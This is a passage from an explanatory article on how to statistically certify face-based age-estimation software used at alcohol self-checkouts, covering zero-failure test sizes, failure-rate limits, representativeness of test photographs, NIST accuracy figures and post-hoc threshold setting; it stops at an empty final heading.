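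Coolen, Coolen-Schrijner and Rahrouh (2005) warn of this sensitivity in *Bayesian reliability demonstration for failure-free periods*. In *On Zero-Failure Testing for Bayesian High-Reliability Demonstration*, Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner (2006) advise against relying too much on mathematical assumptions that the data cannot justify. A record without failures does little to justify them. If a regulator wants a Bayesian result, its rules should specify the prior rather than leave it to the vendor. Rahrouh's choice has a practical advantage, because Bayesian and classical assessors would ask for the same number of cases.

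Shops are more likely to ask whether the software will make a mistake in the next month or year, and assessors can use the Bayesian approach to answer that too. With Rahrouh's preferred prior, software that has handled N cases without a failure has a probability of N/(N + m) of handling the next m without one. Software that has just passed a 2,995-case test therefore has only an even chance of stopping the next 2,995 under-18s without a miss. For a 95% chance, the test needs 19 times as many cases as the software will face in the period. A shop that expects 100 under-age attempts in a month would need a test of 1,900 cases with no failures.

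### Good software can fail

The formula protects the shop and the regulator from bad software, but it doesn't protect a developer from having good software fail the test. Engineers call the chance of this the *producer's risk*, and it is large in a zero-failure test.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 2,995 cases | Chance of passing 4,603 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 10% |
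| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 96% |

Software that is five times better than the 0.1% claim has only slightly more than an even chance of passing the 95% test. Software that is ten times better still fails the test about a quarter of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, software must be about 58 times better than the claim, and this ratio is about the same for any small limit. A regulator who raises the confidence to 99% makes good software more likely to fail the test, as the right-hand column shows.

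So a failed test is weak evidence that the software is unfit. It shows only that the vendor has not demonstrated the claim.

A vendor can estimate its risk of failing in advance from its own tests, using Rahrouh's N/(N + m). After 10,000 clean in-house cases of the same kind as the official ones, the chance of passing a 2,995-case test is about 77%. A 95% chance would take about 57,000 clean cases. Few vendors will have that many photographs of under-18s with verified ages, so most will look for another way to improve their chances. They can raise the threshold, which causes more false alarms, or ask for a longer test that allows a failure or two.

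### How low should the limit be?

Even a limit of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 misses per million positive cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many positive cases there are and how much harm each miss does.

Suppose that under-18s try to buy alcohol at a chain's self-checkouts 50,000 times a year. A limit of 5% would allow up to 2,500 illegal sales, 1% would allow 500, and 0.1% would allow 50. The regulator can therefore set the limit by deciding how many illegal sales it will accept. If it will accept at most 100 a year, the limit is 100/50,000, or 0.2%, and the test needs 1,497 cases. The weak point is the figure of 50,000, which is an estimate and could rise if teenagers heard that the self-checkouts were easier to fool than the staff.

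Another way to set the limit is to look at how well people do the job now. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the regulator must then decide, among other things, whether to compare the software with an average person or with the best. In their melanoma example, software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients ought to do better than the dermatologist, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner could acceptably do worse. They also mention reasons to hold software to a higher standard than people, including that its decisions can be hard to contest. If the software does something that nobody did before, there is no record to compare it with, so the regulator has to judge the harm directly.

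The natural comparison for software at the tills is with shop assistants. If test purchases showed that assistants fail to challenge 10% of under-18s, software proven to let through no more than 5% would be an improvement. Anyone who thought the assistants' record unacceptable would want a lower limit.

The assessor must also decide whether the limit applies to under-18s as a whole or to each group separately. An overall limit can hide a much higher failure rate in a small group, and the asylum figures show how large such differences can be. Each separate claim needs a full set of cases, so testing four groups against a limit of 1% takes 1,196 cases instead of 299. Separate claims also increase the developer's risk, because software that misses one in 1,000 in every group passes each group's test 74% of the time but all four only 30% of the time.

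### Who sets the numbers in law

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires testing against thresholds but does not set a failure rate, confidence level or number of cases. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, these systems must be tested before they go on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their intended purpose. The risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable".

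"Threshold" here most naturally means a limit on a measured error rate, not a cutoff such as an estimated age of 25. A zero-failure test fits the wording well because the assessor sets the limit, the confidence level and the number of cases in advance. But a 59-case test fits the wording just as well as a 2,995-case test if a failure rate of 5% is "appropriate" for the purpose.

In most cases the *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, makes that judgement and assesses its own compliance. National authorities can challenge it later. Article 15 of the Act is just as open and requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to set out procedures and leave the hard choices to providers.

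They argue that a uniform limit could not work across uses as varied as those the Act covers. This is convincing for the Act as a whole, but much less so for a single use. A regulator of alcohol sales could set one limit and one confidence level for every vendor, so that shops could compare the results. If each vendor picks its own, a pass at 5% and a pass at 0.1% may look alike on a certificate.

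These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, in fields such as education and law enforcement. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system already on the market when the duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

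The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some kinds of biometric categorisation, and it is not obvious whether a till that estimates ages is one of them. The Act doesn't apply to software sold and used only in England, so the licensing authorities, the retailer or the certifier would have to choose the numbers for it.

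## Collecting the test cases

A supermarket that wants to show a failure rate below 0.2% needs to test 1,497 under-18s with no misses. Testing 1,497 photographs of the same 12-year-old would satisfy the formula but reveal almost nothing about other customers. A test with no misses supports a claim about the failure rate in use only if the cases are independent and their mix matches the population in the claim.

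Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain these conditions to engineers who want to turn a record of failure-free operation into a safety claim. They insist that the inputs in the record must have the same distribution as the inputs in future use, not just a similar one. Their example is software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. The supplier's records don't contain that combination, because nobody triggers the mode in ordinary operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though its inputs match the old record in every other respect. The same could happen to a shop till if teenagers learned how to trigger such a mode and told each other.

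Ladkin and Littlewood also require the tester to detect every failure, and the software to start each test case in the same state. An assessor of age-estimation software can detect every failure only by knowing the true age of everyone in the photographs. The starting state is less of a problem if the program stores no data from earlier photographs.

### Matching the mix

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an example of how the mix of test cases affects measured accuracy. A program that tells dogs from cats correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the true figure is 90.7%. Either tester could have found it by weighting the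 separate accuracies for dogs and cats in that proportion.

After a test with no failures, reweighting the results has no effect, because the observed failure rate is zero in every group. But a mismatch between the test cases and the population still raises the upper limit on the failure rate. Bad software is most likely to pass if all its failures fall in the group with the fewest test cases relative to its share of the population. To find the limit at 95% confidence, the assessor can divide each group's share of the population by its number of test cases, take the largest result and multiply it by three. If the mix of test cases matches the population, every group gives the same result, and the calculation reduces to the rule of three.

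The 1,500-case test in the 2024 proposal has 250 simulated customers of each age from 12 to 17. If half of a shop's under-age customers are 17, the limit on the failure rate is 3 × 0.5/250, or 0.6%, three times the 0.2% the test was designed to show. If the proportions of each age in the test matched those of the shop's under-age customers, with 750 of the 1,500 aged 17, the limit would be 0.2%.

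Age is at least easy to record, but it is harder to allow for the fact that teenagers who look old have more reason to try to buy alcohol. Volunteers recruited through a school are therefore probably easier cases than real under-age customers of the same age. Suppose the oldest-looking third of teenagers make two-thirds of the attempts. The upper limit on the failure rate from a test on ordinary volunteers is then twice as high as it seems. Nobody has a list of the under-18s who try to buy alcohol, so the assessor can't draw a random sample of them. The assessor can instead estimate the mix, for instance from sales that staff refused, or narrow the claim to a population that can be sampled.

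### Easy and hard cases

Unequal difficulty made the earlier 60-case test harder to pass. It can never make a test too lenient if the mix is right, and two cases are enough to see why. Suppose the software fails on one with probability m + d and on the other with probability m − d, so that the average is m. It passes both with probability

(1 − m − d)(1 − m + d) = (1 − m)² − d²

The chance of passing two cases whose failure rates average m is never more than (1 − m)², the chance when both rates equal m. In a longer list, replacing any two unequal rates with their average raises the chance of passing and leaves the overall average unchanged. So software with an average failure rate of m passes N cases with probability at most (1 − m)ᴺ, however unevenly its failures are spread. The number of cases from the standard formula is therefore sufficient, as long as the average failure rate over the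 test cases equals the average in the population.

When failures are rare, differences in failure rate between customers barely affect the chance of passing the test. In the 2024 simulation, each estimated age has a random error with a standard deviation of three years. With the threshold fixed at 25, such software would let through 0.38% of 17-year-olds but only about one 12-year-old in 136,000. Its chance of passing the test with 250 customers of each age is about 23.6%, and giving every customer the average failure rate changes that by only 0.03 percentage points.

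### Several photographs of one person

A lack of independence weakens the result far more. Suppose an assessor has 1,500 photographs of 300 under-18s, five of each. If the photographs were independent, a test with no failures would put the failure rate below 0.2%. But if a 16-year-old's beard makes the software misjudge his age in one photograph, it will probably do the same in the others. If the software gets either all five photographs of a person right or all five wrong, the test effectively has 300 cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1%.

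The truth will usually lie in between. The table gives the chance that software will pass if it misses exactly 0.2% of photographs. Such software should pass only 5% of the time.

| How the software fails | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Independently on each photograph | 5% |
| Half the time, on photographs of 0.4% of people | 31% |
| Every time, on photographs of 0.2% of people | 55% |

In other biometric systems, one person's results can also be closely linked. Czajka and Bowyer (2015) quote figures for a reader at a Purdue University sports centre that recognised people by the shape of their hands. It wrongly rejected 2.26% of users after one try, 1.18% after two and 0.98% after three. If the tries had been independent, the second would have cut the figure to about 0.05%. Most people who failed once failed again because of something about their hands or the way they placed them.

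The same problem arises in face matching when testers use one photograph in several comparisons. Fogliato (2023) warns that this makes the results correlated, so error margins that assume independence are unsuitable.

An assessor therefore has to count cases that are independent of each other. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, discusses a client who has logged about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. The hours are not independent, since a system that is already heading for a crash is much more likely to fail in the next moment than one that has just started. Ladkin suggests counting complete runs from start-up to shutdown, and there are usually far fewer of those than hours. Video frames from a till camera have the same problem, because a few seconds of video of one customer contain hundreds of them.

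The simplest remedy is to use one photograph per person. An assessor who already has five photographs of each person can treat each person as one case, and record a failure if the algorithm misses any of the five. If all 300 people pass, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of people would be missed at least once in five photographs. The share of photographs missed can't be higher than the share of people missed at least once, however closely the five results are linked. The extra photographs make the test harder to pass without adding to the 300 cases.

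Results from different people can also be linked. If the assessor photographs every volunteer in the same school hall, a problem with the lighting there affects all the photographs, and a problem with the lighting in shops may not show up. Spreading the work over several places, days and cameras helps.

### What is wrong with Morph2

Morph2, the face database on which Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared two algorithms, includes some people more than once. Yip, Bingham and colleagues (2018) report in *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* that it contains 55,134 police photographs of 13,617 people, about four per person, and that one person was photographed after 53 separate arrests.

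The estimates in the 2024 paper came from *Rank-consistent ordinal regression for neural networks* (Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka, 2019), which randomly assigned 80% of the photographs to a training set and the other 20% to a test set. This left fewer photographs of the same person in the test set. If everyone had exactly four photographs, the people in the test set would have about 1.4 photographs each in it, on average. But for anyone in the test set, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the other three photographs was in the training set, so the software would have been trained on photographs of nearly everyone it was tested on.

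Paplhám and Franc (2023) found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* that testing a model on people who also appear in its training data is common and makes results too optimistic. Only about 10% of the Morph2 papers they surveyed kept each person's photographs entirely in either the training or the test data. They also found that models did much worse on databases they had not been trained on. A shop's customers are not in the vendor's training data, so an assessor should test on new people, not just new photographs of the same people.

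The mix of people in Morph2 is also wrong for a British supermarket. About 84% are men, and about three-quarters are listed as Black.

More seriously, the "under-18s" in the 2024 paper's Morph2 test appear to be adults. The paper describes 1,550 photographs of people aged 12 to 17, but the youngest people in the database are 16, according to *Gender Effect on Face Recognition for a Large Longitudinal Database* (2018). Ivrissimtzis and colleagues probably mistook numeric labels for ages. They give the range of ages in their test set as 0 to 54. Cao and colleagues' data files for *Rank-consistent Ordinal Regression for Neural Networks* use the numbers 0 to 54 to represent ages 16 to 70, according to the notes published with their code.

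If so, their 12-to-17-year-olds were really 28 to 33, and their adults "aged 25 to 49" were 41 to 65. The earlier comparison of three models is still evidence that retraining can change a result substantially, but its percentages do not show how many adults would be accepted at a till that has to stop children. The mistake doesn't affect the arithmetic of the method or the simulation.

### Nine photographs that misled people

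For their last example, Ivrissimtzis and colleagues used APPA-REAL, a database of photographs in which about 30 people guessed each subject's age. They treated the average guess as if it were a program's estimate, and looked at 215 subjects with recorded ages from 6 to 17.

One of these subjects had a recorded age of 6, plainly a clerical error, and an average guessed age of 42.8. With that photograph included, a zero-failure test would need a threshold of 43, and a shop using it would check the ID of nearly everyone who looked younger than that. Without the photograph, the threshold would fall to 29.

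The average guess was over 25 for nine of the 215 subjects, and the researchers looked at those nine photographs to see what had gone wrong.

| Photographs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wrongly recorded age |
| 1 | Poor image, grainy and with half the face cropped out |
| 4 | Sunglasses, make-up, hairstyle or jewellery; two of the images may also be heavily processed |
| 3 | Apparently real mistakes by the people guessing |

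They add that some of the other eight recorded ages could also be wrong, though less obviously. They consider the test's sensitivity to such errors an advantage, because an average over many photographs would hide them. An adult recorded as a six-year-old would stand out in the test, but an 18-year-old recorded as 17 would not. A child recorded as an adult never enters the set of positive cases, so that error can hide a failure.

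Such errors are not rare. Yip and colleagues found conflicting birthdates for 1,779 people in Morph2, in one case 32 years apart. They resolved most of these by taking the most common date or averaging dates less than a year apart, but gave up on 70 people. An assessor should verify every age before the test, because checking only the photographs that fail would remove errors that hurt the vendor and leave those that help.

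### Removing and adding hard cases

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues conclude that a test set needs careful selection, or vendors may see it as arbitrary and unfair. They would discard poor images unless similar ones are likely to come up in use. They would keep disguises, which they call attack samples, but allow the tester to put them in a separate set. If people find a photograph too hard, the tester could reserve it for a stricter level of certification.

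The condition on poor images is right. If the till's camera never cuts a face in half, removing such photographs brings the test closer to real use. Removing photographs because people find them hard to judge makes the test less realistic, since some real customers are hard to judge, and those are the ones most likely to get alcohol illegally.

Suppose 5% of under-age customers are hard cases because of their appearance or the lighting. The software misses 10% of them and 0.05% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is about 0.55%. The software would have about a 0.03% chance of passing a representative test of 1,497 cases. If the assessor replaces the hard cases with easy ones, that chance rises to 47%. The certified failure rate of "below 0.2%" is then correct for the customers left in the test, but the rate at the till is still about 0.55%.

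An assessor who has tested only the easy 95% of cases knows nothing about how the software handles the other 5%. In the worst case it misses all of them, so the upper limit on the miss rate for the whole population is about 5.2%. A certificate based on a selected set should state which cases the assessor removed and how common they are in use. The assessor should also set the rules for removal before running any software, and base them on conditions at the tills.

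Adding disguises makes the test stricter but does not by itself give a failure rate. Suppose the software stops 1,500 ordinary teenagers and another 300 in disguise. The first result puts the failure rate for ordinary teenagers below 0.2%. The second would put the rate for disguised teenagers below 1% if the 300 were a random sample of the disguises that customers use. But nobody knows the mix of disguises in use, and it will change as teenagers learn what works. Assessors can more safely report the second result as a list of disguises that the software caught.

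"Attack" is also too broad a word for the four photographs in APPA-REAL, because a 17-year-old who wears make-up every day is not trying to fool the algorithm. If the assessor moves all make-up and jewellery into a separate set, the faces left in the main set will be easier to judge than those of ordinary customers. Everyday make-up belongs in the main set, as often as it appears at the tills, while false beards belong in the separate set.

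### Nested test sets

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues built their nested test sets on Morph2 by drawing 600 photographs at random from the set of 1,550, then 200 from the 600 and 60 from the 200. Each larger set is known in advance to be at least as hard to pass as the smaller ones it contains, because an extra case can never make the test easier.

If software fails a zero-failure test, adding more cases can't make it pass. The same is true of tests that allow a fixed number of failures, but not of tests that allow a fixed percentage. For example, software that misses two of 100 faces fails a test that allows 1% failures, but it passes if the tester adds 100 faces that it gets right.

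A larger test set is guaranteed to be at least as hard to pass as a smaller one only if it contains every case in the smaller one, so partial overlap is not enough. In the simulation, each test used a separate sample, and the threshold was 23.4 with 60 positive cases, 26.9 with 600 and 25.1 with 1,500. The 600-case test was the hardest because its sample happened to include one extreme error.

The order also doesn't show how much harder one level is than the next. For one of the Morph2 models, the highest age estimate was already among the first 200 photographs, so adding another 1,350 did not change the threshold. The larger sample can still support a lower limit on the failure rate. With a threshold fixed in advance and a random sample containing one photograph per person, 1,550 cases without a failure would support a limit of about 0.2%, compared with 1.5% for 200.

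That improvement comes from random sampling, not from nesting. If a certifier builds the higher level by adding disguises or photographs that people find hard, passing it is more impressive but does not establish a lower failure rate for ordinary customers. Adding 12-year-olds instead makes the level barely harder, though the formula would give a smaller upper limit on the failure rate because there are more cases. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues left very young children out of their simulation for a similar reason, because easy cases inflate the results. A certificate should therefore describe the cases added at each level, not just name the level.

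### Separate claims for separate groups

A clean result on 1,500 cases supports much weaker claims about parts of the set than about the whole. With 250 cases of each age, the limit for any one age is about 1.2%. A shop might care more about that figure than about the overall 0.2%, especially if most of its under-age customers are 17.

Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks and must miss no more than one in 100 million. It misses one dark-skinned person in 50 million and one light-skinned person in 10 billion. If the two groups are equally common, the system roughly meets the requirement on average, even though it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock concludes that the tester has to show separately for each group that the system meets the limit, using cases representative of that group.

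The number of people needed grows quickly when each group is tested separately. Six one-year age bands, two sexes and three ranges of skin tone make 36 groups. To show with 95% confidence that a group's failure rate is below 1%, an assessor needs to test 299 people in that group without a failure, or 10,764 people across all the groups.

Whether that is enough depends on how the assessor uses the results. If the assessor issues a single certificate, and only when the software misses no test cases in any of the 36 groups, 299 cases per group are enough. Software that misses 1% or more of any group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, and so at most a 5% chance of getting the certificate.

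If the assessor instead publishes a separate verdict on each of the 36 groups, software that misses exactly 1% of every group has an 84% chance of getting at least one undeserved pass. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the assessor can divide the 5% equally among the groups. Each group then needs 655 people, since ln(0.05/36)/ln(0.99) is 654.6, and the total rises to 23,580.

The single certificate requires fewer people but is very hard to earn. Software that misses one person in 1,000 in every group, a tenth of the claimed limit, passes the 10,764-case test about once in 50,000 attempts. To have a 95% chance of passing, it could miss only about one person in 210,000. A regulator who wants separate limits may have to accept higher limits or allow some failures.

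An assessor can deal with age using fewer volunteers by testing only 17-year-olds. If the software misses 17-year-olds at least as often as anyone younger, a limit on the miss rate for 17-year-olds also holds for all under-18s. A clean result from 299 volunteers, all aged 17, would therefore support a limit of 1% for under-18s of any age mix. The assessor should check the assumption on some younger children, but no longer needs to know how many 14-year-olds try to buy alcohol.

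### Finding the children

Databases of adult faces can include millions of people, but photographs of children with verified ages are scarce. In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), companies and other specialists said that existing sets of children's faces cover tens or at most hundreds of subjects. US government databases are far larger, but the estimate fairly describes what a small British certifier can expect to obtain. Such a certifier may have difficulty finding even 299 subjects, and will certainly have difficulty finding 2,995.

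One participant suggested that a representative set for outside testing would need at least 15,000 people, at about £50 each, for a total of £750,000. Another participant thought £50 was sensible, but there was no firmer evidence for the figure. At that price, the photographs for a test of the 0.1% claim would cost about £150,000. Testing 36 groups against a limit of 1% would cost about £540,000 with 299 people in each group, and nearly £1.2 million with 655. Finding children from small minorities would probably cost more than the average.

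These sums are too large for many certifiers. One organisation that assesses age-estimation software told the department that it had considered building its own set. It gave up because the cost would have exceeded £1 million and it could not have recovered enough from vendors in three to five years. The department sees a case for considering public funding, although it found little evidence of how much better the software would become.

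The passport and driving-licence agencies hold large collections of photographs, but people did not provide them for this purpose, so using them raises questions of consent and data protection. The photographs also lack the variety of lighting, angles and expressions found in ordinary use, so a program that passes on them may still fail at a badly lit till. The study found no synthetic images that could be used instead.

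The study considers consent the only workable legal basis for taking new photographs, and a parent or guardian must give it for children under 13. The assessor also needs proof of age, because children might misstate their age if simply asked. Requiring a passport or birth certificate makes the recorded ages more reliable, but it excludes children who have neither and so makes the sample less representative. The assessor could reduce this problem by accepting other evidence of age, such as the photo ID cards that many British teenagers use.

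The way the assessor collects the photographs also matters. The study suggests letting people take their own with an app, or setting up booths in schools and clinics. Either could produce a useful range of faces, but selfies differ from pictures taken by a till camera. To test a claim about tills, the assessor should use the same model of camera as the tills do, mounted at the same height.

People must be able to withdraw their consent, including children who grow old enough to decide for themselves. Each withdrawal removes a case, which can only make the test easier to pass. If the set has exactly 2,995 people, a single withdrawal leaves it too small to support the 0.1% claim in the next test, so the assessor should recruit more people than the formula requires.

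## Setting the decision threshold and measuring the false alarms

Once the assessor has the photographs, someone has to decide how old a customer must look before the till allows the sale. The vendor can set this threshold before the test, which the software then passes or fails. In the 2024 proposal, the assessor instead sets it from the test results, and products differ in how many adults they stop.

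### The procedure

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the threshold just above the highest age that the software estimates for any under-18 in the test, then report the true negative rate on adults. Suppose the highest estimate among 1,497 under-18s is 27.2. The threshold goes just above 27.2, regardless of the other 1,496 estimates. If 2,200 of 3,000 adults get an estimate above the threshold, the true negative rate is 73%.

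If the vendor had named a threshold of 25 in advance, the software would have failed this test with two misses. With a more cautious threshold of 30, it would have passed, but it would stop more adults than the evidence requires. Setting the threshold after the test avoids both outcomes, but then no software ever fails, so the shop has to judge whether a threshold of 27.2 and a true negative rate of 73% are good enough.

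### Why the threshold is well above 18

Some shops follow a policy called Challenge 25, under which staff ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID. The seven years between 18 and 25 are a buffer against misjudged ages, and software needs one for the same reason. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), a report on a trial in Australia, calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age limit. Even the best systems in the trial were off by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. The operator must either accept some errors or add a buffer, which will stop some adults, who then need another way to prove their age.

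*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's main report on age-estimation software, measures the false alarms that buffers of different sizes produce. NIST fixed the thresholds in advance and ran every algorithm at each one. The table shows results for four of the algorithms from the August 2025 update, tested on photographs from US immigration offices. The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71.

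| Software | 17-year-olds let through at 25 | 17-year-olds let through at 28 | Adults stopped at 25 | Adults stopped at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula 000 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Incode 001 | 5.3% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Yoti 003 | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Perfect estimates | 0% | 0% | 13.0% | 18.5% |

The last row shows that most of the false alarms come from the buffer itself. At a threshold of 25, software that estimated every age correctly would still stop all the 18-to-24-year-olds, who make up 13% of these adults. Yoti's software stopped fewer adults than that, which is possible only if it estimated that some people under 25 were 25 or older. It also let through the most 17-year-olds of the four.

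Newer software still needs a large buffer. In NIST's report of May 2026, the lowest miss rate at a threshold of 25 was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. If that rate held for an assessor's own cases, the software would pass a 59-case test at that threshold about 36% of the time, and a 299-case test less than 1% of the time. It would need a higher threshold to show a failure rate below 1% on those cases.

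### Scores that leave out the threshold

Developers often compare classifiers by the area under the ROC curve. For age estimation, the curve plots the share of adults let through against the share of under-18s let through at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen adult a higher estimated age than a randomly chosen under-18. The 2024 procedure uses only the point on the curve where no under-18 in the test gets through and as many adults as possible do.

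The two measures can rank programs in opposite orders. Suppose program A ranks 99 of 100 under-18s below every adult, but ranks the last one above every adult. Its area under the curve is 0.99, but a threshold that stops all 100 under-18s also stops every adult. Program B ranks 80% of adults above every under-18 and can't distinguish the other 20% from under-18s. Its area is 0.90, but it can stop every under-18 while letting through 80% of adults.

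The average error in years can mislead in the same way. Hanaoka and colleagues consider it the wrong measure for age checks because it does not show how many estimates are far too high. In their results, Incode 001 and an algorithm from Ondato both had an average error of 3.1 years for people aged 18 to 24, but at a threshold of 25, Incode's let through 5.3% of 17-year-olds and Ondato's let through 10.8%. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* that the rankings in NIST's tests also shift with the weight given to each age, the mix of people, the image resolution and the threshold. A shop should therefore compare products at the thresholds it would use, on customers like its own.

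### One extreme error in the simulation

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues first tried their procedure on simulated customers, whose estimated ages had bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of three years. They ran it three times, with 60, 600 and 1,500 positive cases, and each time measured the false alarms on 100 adults of each age from 18 to 50.

The columns for the threshold set and the adults let through give their results. The last two columns follow from the simulation's assumptions and show the threshold that half of all repeated runs would exceed and the true failure rate at the threshold in their results.

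| Positive cases | Limit on failure rate | Threshold set | Adults let through, 18–50 | Adults let through, 25–50 | Median threshold | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 23.4 | 82.1% | 97.5% | 22.3 | 0.45% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 26.9 | 71.3% | 89.5% | 24.8 | 0.011% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 25.1 | 76.6% | 93.9% | 25.7 | 0.087% |

Larger tests tend to produce higher thresholds because they are more likely to include an extreme error. The 600-case test produced the highest threshold because of a rare outlier, an estimated age of 26.9. Even for a 17-year-old, that is an overestimate of 9.9 years, which happens to about one 17-year-old in 2,000. A 600-case test would include an estimate that high about one time in 15.

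It is less unusual for the 600-case threshold to exceed the 1,500-case one. The two tests have the same mix of ages and together contain 2,100 cases, so the highest estimate overall falls in the smaller test 600/2,100 of the time, or 29%. The outlier also made the test much stricter than the claim required. The true failure rate at a threshold of 26.9 is about a fortieth of the 0.5% limit, and the higher threshold makes the shop stop some 175 more of the 3,300 adults than it would after the 1,500-case test.

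The simulation probably makes the method look less burdensome than it is, because large errors are more common in real software than in a bell curve. The simulated errors average 2.4 years, and at a threshold of 25 only 0.38% of 17-year-olds get through. Ten of the algorithms in the NIST update had similar average errors for people aged 18 to 24, between 2.2 and 2.6 years, but they let through 1.9% to 6.4% of 17-year-olds at the same threshold.

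### Which adults get through

One of the two true negative rates in the table covers only adults aged 25 and over. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues report it because a shop that already runs Challenge 25 wants to stop a 22-year-old anyway, whereas stopping someone aged 25 or over adds to the shop's work.

Measuring the false-alarm rate is easier than testing the software on under-18s, because photographs of adults are easy to find. With 3,300 of them, the random error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. The mix of ages among the adults affects the result more. At the threshold of 25.1, the simulated software let through 94% of adults aged 25 to 50 but only about 12% of those aged 18 to 24. In a shop next to a university, where half the adult customers are under 25, it would let through only about 53% of adults, compared with 77% in the simulation.

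The reported rate also applies only to the threshold from that test. Another random sample of 1,500 under-18s would give a somewhat different threshold, and so a different rate. A vendor that quotes a true negative rate should therefore give the threshold, the number of under-18s used to set it and the ages of the adults.

### Does choosing the threshold afterwards weaken the claim?

Setting the threshold after seeing the results gives exactly as strong a guarantee as having the vendor fix it in advance, if the cases are a random sample of the population in the claim. The practice worried Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, and it does look like fitting the test to the results.

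The proof goes back to the American statistician Samuel Wilks, who published in 1941 on the sample sizes needed for such limits. Walter Shewhart, an engineer in the Bell telephone companies, had asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced parts, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wilks, S. S.* For example, a manufacturer might want to know how many bolts to measure before saying that nearly all bolts from the same machine are thinner than the thickest one measured. Wilks called such bounds tolerance limits.

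For age estimation, let *q* be the age such that exactly a share *p* of under-18s in the population get an estimate above it. If *p* is 5%, then 5% of under-18s get an estimate above *q*. Nobody knows the value of *q*, but the argument works without it.

If the highest estimate in the test is *q* or more, at most 5% of under-18s score above the threshold, and the claim is true. The claim can be false only if the highest estimate is below *q*, which means that all N estimates are below *q*. Each one is below *q* with probability 1 − p, so for independent cases:

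chance that the true failure rate exceeds p = (1 − p)ᴺ

The confidence is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same as for a threshold fixed in advance. With 59 cases and a limit of 5%, the chance of a false claim is 4.8% either way. *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits*, a set of statistical tables, lists the required sample sizes and credits Wilks with the general method. The result holds for any continuous distribution, so the software's errors don't have to follow a bell curve. If the software gives ages in whole years, several people can share the highest estimate, but the guarantee still holds as long as the till stops everyone with that estimate.

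The result also holds for a test with fixed numbers of each age, provided the mix of ages matches the population. The chance that all N estimates fall below *q* is then at most (1 − p)ᴺ, for the reason given earlier about cases of unequal difficulty.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) proved the same result for any type of classifier. Their method ranks the scores of the cases that matter most and picks one of them as the threshold. With the minimum number of cases, which is 59 for a 5% limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, the threshold has to be the highest score. With more cases, the tester can use a lower-ranked score and so allow some failures. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, sets several thresholds this way for problems with more than two classes.

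Tong and colleagues also use a simulation to show the problem with relying on the observed failure rate alone. In each of 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases, they picked the lowest threshold that misclassified no more than 5% of the sample. The true failure rate was above 5% at about half of these thresholds. Cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over several parts of the data, did no better. A tester who needs 95% confidence has to set a stricter threshold than the one that just meets the limit in the sample.

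### A guarantee that covers every product

Setting the threshold afterwards helps a buyer who wants to know how many certificates are wrong. In an ordinary pass-or-fail test at 95% confidence, 38% of passes could be false if most vendors submitted bad software. In the 2024 procedure, every product gets a certificate, and each has at most a 5% chance of a threshold that is too low. So on average, at most 5% of certificates are false, whatever the vendors submit.

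Wilks's argument also gives the chance of a mistake among future customers. If the next under-18 at the till comes from the same population as the N test cases, each of the N + 1 people is equally likely to get the highest estimate. So the chance that the next one scores above the threshold is 1 in N + 1, or 1 in 2,996 after a 2,995-case test. The chance that none of the next *m* under-18s scores above it is N/(N + m). Rahrouh's preferred prior gave the same figure for software that had passed at a fixed threshold, but here the assessor doesn't need a prior.

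### What breaks the guarantee

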